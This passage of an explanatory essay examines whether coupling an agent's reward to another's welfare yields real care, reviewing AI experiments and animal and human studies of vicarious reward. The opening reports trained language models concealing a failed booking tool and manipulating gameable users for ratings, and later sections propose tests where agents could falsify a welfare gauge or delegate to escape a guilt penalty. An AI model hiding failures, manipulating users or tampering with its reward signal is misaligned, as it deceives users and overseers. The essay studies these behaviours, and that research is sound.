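These experiments also don't show what an agent does when honest help would raise its reward, and neither better signals nor real people would fill that gap. The booking tool always failed, so the model could never get anyone a ticket. It could only admit the failure or hide it, and hiding it earned better ratings. In the therapy conversations the model could give a helpful reply, but gameable users rated that reply poorly. In both cases training reinforced the behaviour it rewarded, much as Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents learned to eat. The experiments do show that ordinary training readily produces manipulation, even in a model with safety training and even when manipulation raises reward with very few people.

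### The missing experiment

A more direct test would give a coupled agent both a way to help and a way to falsify the signal. It could add the gauge and button from the first section to Yoshida and Man's line of five positions, with the button next to the food. The partner's energy would affect the possessor's reward only through the gauge, and pressing the button would fix the reading at "full" for the rest of the episode. The experimenter would record the partner's true energy but keep it out of the reward. The partner would visibly weaken as it starved, to keep the test fair.

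The possessor would have a strong incentive to press the button. In the earlier example with the squared drive, giving one piece of food to a partner at −0.5 earns the possessor 0.09w. Pressing the button immediately earns 0.25w, as much as giving five pieces, and the partner's later hunger never affects the possessor's reward.

If the button were there from the start of training, the agent would predictably learn to press it. A more informative test would add the button only after the agent had learned to feed its partner reliably, and switch off learning at that point, so that the agent's choice showed what it had come to value. An agent might still ignore the button only because it could not predict what it did, so the experimenter would first have to teach it the button's effects, for instance by training its predictions on recorded presses with the rewards removed.

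The experimenter could then vary the penalty for pressing the button. If the agent kept feeding its partner when pressing would have earned more, the reward it gave up would measure how much it valued the partner's welfare beyond the reading. Switching learning back on would show how long this preference lasted. In the earlier worked example, the agent came to prefer the false signal after four tries, but that number depended on an assumed learning rate.

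Several comparisons would help interpret the result. An agent whose reward came from the partner's true energy should have no reason to press the button. A second button, attached to a display that doesn't affect the reward, would measure how much of the pressing comes from curiosity. Replacing the button with a shutter that hides the gauge would test whether the agent avoids the signal. Repeating the experiments at several coupling weights would test the prediction that a stronger weight makes manipulation more attractive.

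A version for language models could fix the booking task. The usual tool would still fail, but a slower route would succeed after many more steps, so the model could get the ticket, admit that it had failed or falsely report success. The user would rate the conversation before finding out whether they had a ticket. The method of Højmark and colleagues could then teach one copy of the model that its reward depends on the rating, and another that it depends on the ticket. A model that cared whether the user could travel would take the slower route in both cases, while a reward-seeker would take it only if it believed that its reward depended on the ticket. In an online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers agreed that the method could be used to study sycophancy, though the team had hardly explored such uses.

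## What vicarious reward in brains shows

The missing experiment would matter less if we already knew the answer from animals. Mothers care for their babies, and a baby's state affects how its mother feels. If animals in general come to care through this kind of coupling, working examples of coupled agents already exist, and a designer could study how they develop care.

However, that argument assumes that animals have vicarious reward, which is a reward response in one animal to a reward that another receives. It also assumes that this response causes their helping rather than just accompanying it, and that they keep helping even when they could make themselves feel better with less effort, for instance by leaving.

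### Finding a reward that went to someone else

Researchers can look for vicarious reward in an animal's choices. The review *Sharing Positive Affective States Amongst Rodents* reports that rats and mice prefer an action that feeds both themselves and another animal to one that feeds only themselves. Mice also prefer feeding another mouse to feeding nobody when they get nothing either way, so a liking for equal shares can't be the whole explanation. The preference disappears when a toy replaces the other mouse.

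Researchers can also look for brain activity that varies with another's reward, or with a prediction error about that reward. A prediction error is the difference between the expected and actual outcomes, and it drives the same kind of value update that artificial agents use. Electrodes record single neurons, while functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which roughly follow the activity of whole regions. Lockwood, O’Nell and Apps (2020), in *Anterior cingulate cortex*, give the example of returning a dropped notebook. If you imagine the owner's relief, you can learn from it much as you would from a reward of your own.

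Much of this activity appears in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Some researchers include parts of the anterior cingulate in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

The cingulate also responds to other animals' pain. In *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019) found neurons there that fire both when a rat is in pain and when it watches another rat receive shocks. A program trained to estimate the strength of the other rat's shocks from these neurons could also estimate the strength of the observing rat's own pain. So the overlap between self and other that Millidge's argument starts from exists, but it doesn't settle the argument, because Byrnes accepts the overlap and disputes only that it leads to care.

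Researchers have to see how animals behave without this activity to find out whether it makes them help, because none of these recordings can establish cause.

### Keeping old preferences without forming new ones

Basile, Schafroth and colleagues (2020), in *The anterior cingulate cortex is necessary for forming prosocial preferences*, tested six rhesus monkeys, each facing a familiar partner. On every trial, a cue on a screen showed whether the offer was juice for the monkey, for its partner or for neither. The monkey accepted the offer by moving its eyes to a target, or refused it by looking away too early. It got no juice from the last two kinds of offer, so a monkey with no interest in its partner should have accepted them equally often. All six accepted more of the offers that gave juice to the partner. This preference disappeared when the juice went into a measuring cylinder instead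 of to the partner.

The researchers then destroyed neurons in the anterior cingulate of three monkeys and left the other three intact. They tested all six again, first with the old cues and then with new ones. The table shows how many monkeys favoured rewarding their partner over rewarding neither monkey. The numbers in brackets are the share of partner-reward offers they accepted minus the share of no-reward offers they accepted.

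| Group | Before surgery | Old cues, after surgery | New cues, after surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surgery | 3 of 3 (0.11) | 3 of 3 (0.14) | 2 of 3 |
| Cingulate damage | 3 of 3 (0.13) | 3 of 3 (0.06) | 0 of 3 |

The damaged monkeys still learned to prefer the new cue that brought them juice by the end of their first session with the new cues. But after 40 sessions none of them reliably favoured its partner, although monkeys had typically needed only about 20 sessions to form the original preference.

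Lockwood and colleagues conclude that learning what benefits another and preferring to benefit them are separate processes, and that only the learning depends on the cingulate. They point out that a person may therefore fail to help without meaning any harm, because they never learned what would help. The claim that preference doesn't depend on the cingulate is a little too strong. In monkeys with cingulate damage, the existing preference fell by about half, although with three animals this could be due to chance.

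The same separation can occur in an artificial agent, because its value function remains after the reward that trained it is gone. Suppose a designer sets w to zero after an agent has learned to pull a lever that feeds its partner. If the agent stops learning about that lever, it will keep pulling it, but it will never learn to value a second lever that also feeds the partner. The monkeys are more like Yoshida and Man's agents, which the coupling shaped during training, than like Sanyal's controller, which needed the coupling each time it planned.

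Basile and colleagues suggest that the monkeys kept helping after they lost the reward for it because they had come to like the old cue itself, whatever it led to. Continued helping therefore need not mean that an agent cares a great deal. If this explanation is right, the preference should slowly fade, because the lesioned monkeys no longer experience anything that would renew it. Such a habit also doesn't extend to a new setting, and here changing the cues was enough to end the helping.

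The experiment is small, and one of the undamaged monkeys also failed to form a preference for the new cues. If the surgery had made no difference, there would still be a one-in-five chance that both successful monkeys belonged to the undamaged group. Two of the monkeys with brain damage developed a slight preference for giving juice to the cylinder, which the researchers didn't expect. Lockwood and colleagues add that the damage might have stopped the monkeys from associating a new cue with their partner. In that case, they might still have found the partner's juice rewarding but been unable to learn which cue produced it.

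Helping also took no juice away from the monkeys, so these results don't show what a monkey would give up for its partner.

### Learning on behalf of a stranger

In a larger test, *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* (Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) compared 28 patients with ventromedial damage, 21 patients with damage elsewhere and 124 healthy people. Participants repeatedly chose between two symbols, one of which won points 75% of the time and the other 25%. Depending on the block, the points became money for the participant, became money for a stranger or were worth nothing. The researchers told participants that the stranger didn't know about the payments, so participants had no reason to expect thanks or a returned favour.

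Patients with ventromedial damage chose the better symbol only 57% of the time when they played for the stranger, which was not significantly better than chance. The same patients beat chance when they played for themselves or for no one, and both comparison groups beat chance in every condition. The patients' result for the stranger was close to significance, so it doesn't show that they couldn't learn for someone else at all. On questionnaires, they reported about as much empathy as the comparison groups.

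To find out what had gone wrong, Gueguen and colleagues fitted learning models to the choices and estimated how much each outcome changed a person's expectations. Each block lasted 16 trials, so slow learners had little time to catch up.

The patients learned more slowly from wins for the stranger than from wins for no one. They also reacted more strongly to disappointing results for the stranger than for themselves, which would make them too quick to abandon a good symbol. Slow learning from the stranger's wins was linked to damage in the subgenual cingulate, the lowest part of the cingulate. Earlier imaging studies had found prediction errors for other people's rewards in the same place.

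These patients did worse when playing for a stranger than for no one, which a coupling weight of zero doesn't explain. With a weight of zero, money for a stranger would matter no more to them than worthless points, and they would learn equally well for the stranger and for no one. The patients had also lost the usual advantage of playing for themselves over playing for no one. They may have had trouble keeping track of whose reward was whose, which Basile and colleagues suggest as one explanation for their monkeys' behavior.

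The healthy participants chose more accurately for themselves than for no one, but were no more accurate for the stranger. By the model's estimate, they did learn slightly faster from the stranger's wins. So healthy people may well find a stranger's reward rewarding, but in this task the effect was too weak to improve their choices.

### Whose rewards count

Vicarious reward also depends on who receives the reward. In a brain-imaging study by Mobbs and colleagues, people watching a game show responded more strongly to wins by contestants they found likeable and similar to themselves. *Sharing Positive Affective States Amongst Rodents* reports that rank affects generosity in both rats and mice. Mice are also more generous to recipients they know. Familiarity makes no difference to rats, but they give more to a recipient that shows it wants the food.

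Even with the same partner, the preference can reverse. Basile and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which monkeys would rather give juice to a partner than to nobody, but would also rather drink alone than have the partner drink too. No single coupling weight can produce both choices. If a monkey's own drink is worth 1 to it and its partner's drink is worth w, the first choice requires a positive w, because giving juice to nobody is worth 0. The second requires a negative w, because drinking together is worth 1 + w and drinking alone is worth 1. Byrnes's account of sympathy allows for this, because he holds that the weight a person gives to another's reward changes with how they see the other at that moment.

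People also respond much more to their own rewards than to a partner's. In *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* (Gädeke, Willems and colleagues, 2026), participants first played an ice-breaking game with a partner to build some connection. They then played a game with choices between a sure payment and a lottery with two equally likely results. Sometimes the participant chose for both players, sometimes the partner appeared to, and sometimes the participant played alone. Participants rated their happiness every two trials.

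Across two studies, a participant's own winnings explained 16% and 20% of the variation in happiness, while the partner's explained 5% and 6%. The figures for the partner's winnings are probably too high, because a safe choice paid both players the same amount, so some of the happiness attributed to the partner's payment must have come from the participant's own.

### Rats that give up a lever

The monkeys and the patients had nothing to lose by helping, but the rats in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats* (Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues, 2020) had to give up something they wanted. Each rat could press either of two levers for a sugar pellet, and one lever was twice as hard to press as the other. Once the rat had shown which lever it preferred, the researchers set that lever to shock a second rat in the next compartment.

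Over the next three days, the 24 rats in the main group used their preferred lever less. Nine of them (38%) cut their use significantly, by between 25% and 80%, while the others changed little. In a comparison group of eight rats, the neighbours received equally many shocks, but at times unrelated to lever presses. None of those eight rats switched, so rats changed levers only when their own action caused the neighbour's distress.

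The researchers made the levers equally easy to press but had the harmful one deliver more food, to test how much food a rat would give up to avoid pressing it.

| Pellets from the harmful lever | Pellets from the harmless lever | Rats that switched |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 of 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 of 11 |

Some rats would give up one pellet to spare another rat a shock, but none would give up two. The first test for care requires this kind of measurement.

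The 2025 review *Exploring rodent prosociality* describes a later version of the task by Hess and colleagues, in which the harmless lever gave no food. Female rats delivered more shocks for food than males did, whereas the original experiment found no difference between the sexes.

In *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress*, rats were slower and less likely to press a lever for food when pressing it would shock another rat, but they held back more often when they would be shocked themselves.

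A rat's own experience of shocks also matters. All the rats in the main group had received a few before the test. In a group that had not, only 2 of 14 switched, which could easily be chance. A rat may need to have felt a shock before it can interpret another rat's reaction to one. Yoshida and Man's later agents similarly had to learn to read their own expressions before they could read a partner's.

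When Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues gave rats about 480 extra training trials to establish a strong and stable preference, the rats as a group no longer switched. A coupled agent might behave the same way if its coupling began only after it had formed a habit.

The anterior cingulate matters here too. Rats switched less after the researchers injected this region with a drug that temporarily silences neurons than after they injected it with salt water. The drug was active in every session, so the experiment can't show whether these rats failed to learn that the lever was harmful or learned it but didn't act on it.

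It is also unclear what the switching rats wanted. Peggy Mason, a neurobiologist who wasn't involved in the study, told National Geographic that they were "getting a vicarious experience that is unpleasant for them." A rat might switch levers only to end that experience, or to spare its neighbour. An experimenter could tell these motives apart by adding a third lever that blocked the sight and sound of the neighbour without stopping the shocks.

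### When the observer can leave

In 1981, C. Daniel Batson and colleagues gave people a similar choice to test whether people ever help for another person's sake. Their empathy-altruism hypothesis holds that people do when they feel empathic concern, which In-Mind's *Altruism* describes as feeling for someone in need rather than feeling what that person feels. Simple reward coupling is closer to sharing the other person's feelings.

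In *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981), 44 female students watched another student receive electric shocks and could then offer to take the remaining shocks themselves. The researchers varied how much empathy the observers felt and whether those who refused could easily leave or had to keep watching.

Someone who wants only to relieve their own distress should help when they would otherwise have to watch, and leave when leaving is easy. Observers who felt little empathy tended to behave this way, but those who felt a lot were as ready to help when they could easily leave as when they couldn't. This is the best evidence here that care can persist when avoidance is possible, but it comes from people, whose behaviour has many causes besides vicarious reward.

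One objection is that people who leave the room still know the shocks are continuing. Those who feel most for the victim may expect to keep thinking about her, so taking her place could be the easiest way for them to feel better. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to prove that people are selfless, but it matters less to a designer, who would want an agent's distress to continue after it looked away, as with the belief-based rewards that Everitt and colleagues discuss.

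Batson's group went on to test other selfish explanations. Cialdini, Brown and colleagues listed the results in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997). Batson's group had reported evidence that empathy leads people to help even when they aren't trying to avoid disapproval, guilt, shame or sadness, or to share in the other person's joy. Other researchers had generally supported the hypothesis too.

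Cialdini and colleagues still objected that ruling out one selfish motive in one experiment and another in the next doesn't rule out selfishness, because different motives may operate in different situations. They also proposed a selfish motive that nobody had properly tested. When we feel close to someone, we may see part of ourselves in them, so helping them is partly helping ourselves.

In their first study, 90 students each thought about a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a family member who had just been evicted. The students chose how much help they would offer, from nothing or an apartment guide up to a place to stay, and rated their empathic concern and their feeling of "oneness" with the person. Empathic concern no longer predicted how much they would help once the researchers took oneness into account, and two further studies gave the same result. However, the students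 only said what they would do, while Batson's observers believed they were volunteering for shocks.

Oneness depends on closeness, so a person who helps because of it will do less for a stranger. This matters more than whether such help counts as selfless, which makes no difference to the four tests for robust care.

Animals are therefore weaker evidence that reward coupling can produce robust care than the example of the mother and baby suggests. Vicarious reward exists, and damage to the brain regions involved makes it harder to learn what benefits others. But it is selective and often weak, and it works alongside habit, guilt, concern for approval and a sense of closeness. Nobody has shown that it would produce lasting care without them.

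### Fitting guilt to people's feelings

A designer might still use data from people to decide how strong a social reward should be. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried this with data from the lottery experiment. Gädeke and colleagues had found that people felt worse about a partner's bad result when they, rather than the partner, had chosen the lottery. They interpret this difference as guilt. A small area in the left anterior insula, a region that earlier studies had linked to guilt, showed the same difference. Guilt in this sense depends on who caused the loss, whereas the inequity penalty of Hughes and colleagues depends on who has more.

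Mehta and Shah estimated the size of this difference at 1.118 and used it as a weight in the reward of two learning agents that took turns to choose for both:

reward = own payoff − w × partner's shortfall

The shortfall is how far the partner's payoff falls below the lottery's average, and it counts only if the agent chose the lottery. Suppose a lottery pays 40 or 10 with equal probability, for an average of 25. Half the time the partner gets 10, which is 15 below the average, so the expected penalty is 7.5w. With the fitted weight, the agent should choose the lottery only if its average exceeds the sure payment by more than about 8.4.

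| Weight | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 10.1% |
| 0.5 (constant) | 15.0% |
| 1 (constant) | 39.8% |
| 1.118 (fitted) | 45.9% |
| People choosing for both players | 48.4% |

The fitted weight came closest to human behaviour, and Mehta and Shah conclude that designers should measure such weights instead of guessing them. But the standard error of the fitted weight is 7.39, so the data are compatible with any weight from about −13 to 16. Mehta and Shah also trained the agents only once at each weight, so the small difference between the results for 1 and 1.118 could be due to chance.

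The paper calls the weight neurally calibrated, but it comes entirely from happiness ratings, not brain scans. This creates a problem with units, because the weight is in points on a happiness scale from 0 to 100, but the formula multiplies it by a payoff. If participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have given a weight of about 0.11, and the agents would probably have behaved almost as selfishly as those with no guilt.

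Matching the human rate of safe choices is also weak evidence that the agents share people's motives. In the brain-imaging study, participants chose the lottery about as often when they played alone as when they chose for both players, so guilt doesn't seem to explain their caution. The agents were cautious only because of the guilt penalty. If they played alone, the penalty wouldn't apply, and they would presumably go back to choosing the lottery about 90% of the time.

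The penalty applies only to the agent that makes the choice, so an agent could also avoid it by not choosing. Gädeke and colleagues found that people were less happy when the decision was theirs, whatever the result. They also cite a study by Edelson and colleagues in which most people avoided deciding for a group when they could delegate, although guilt didn't explain this. An agent with Mehta and Shah's reward would have a direct incentive to delegate if it could, because it would incur no penalty for its partner's choice, however badly the partner then fared.
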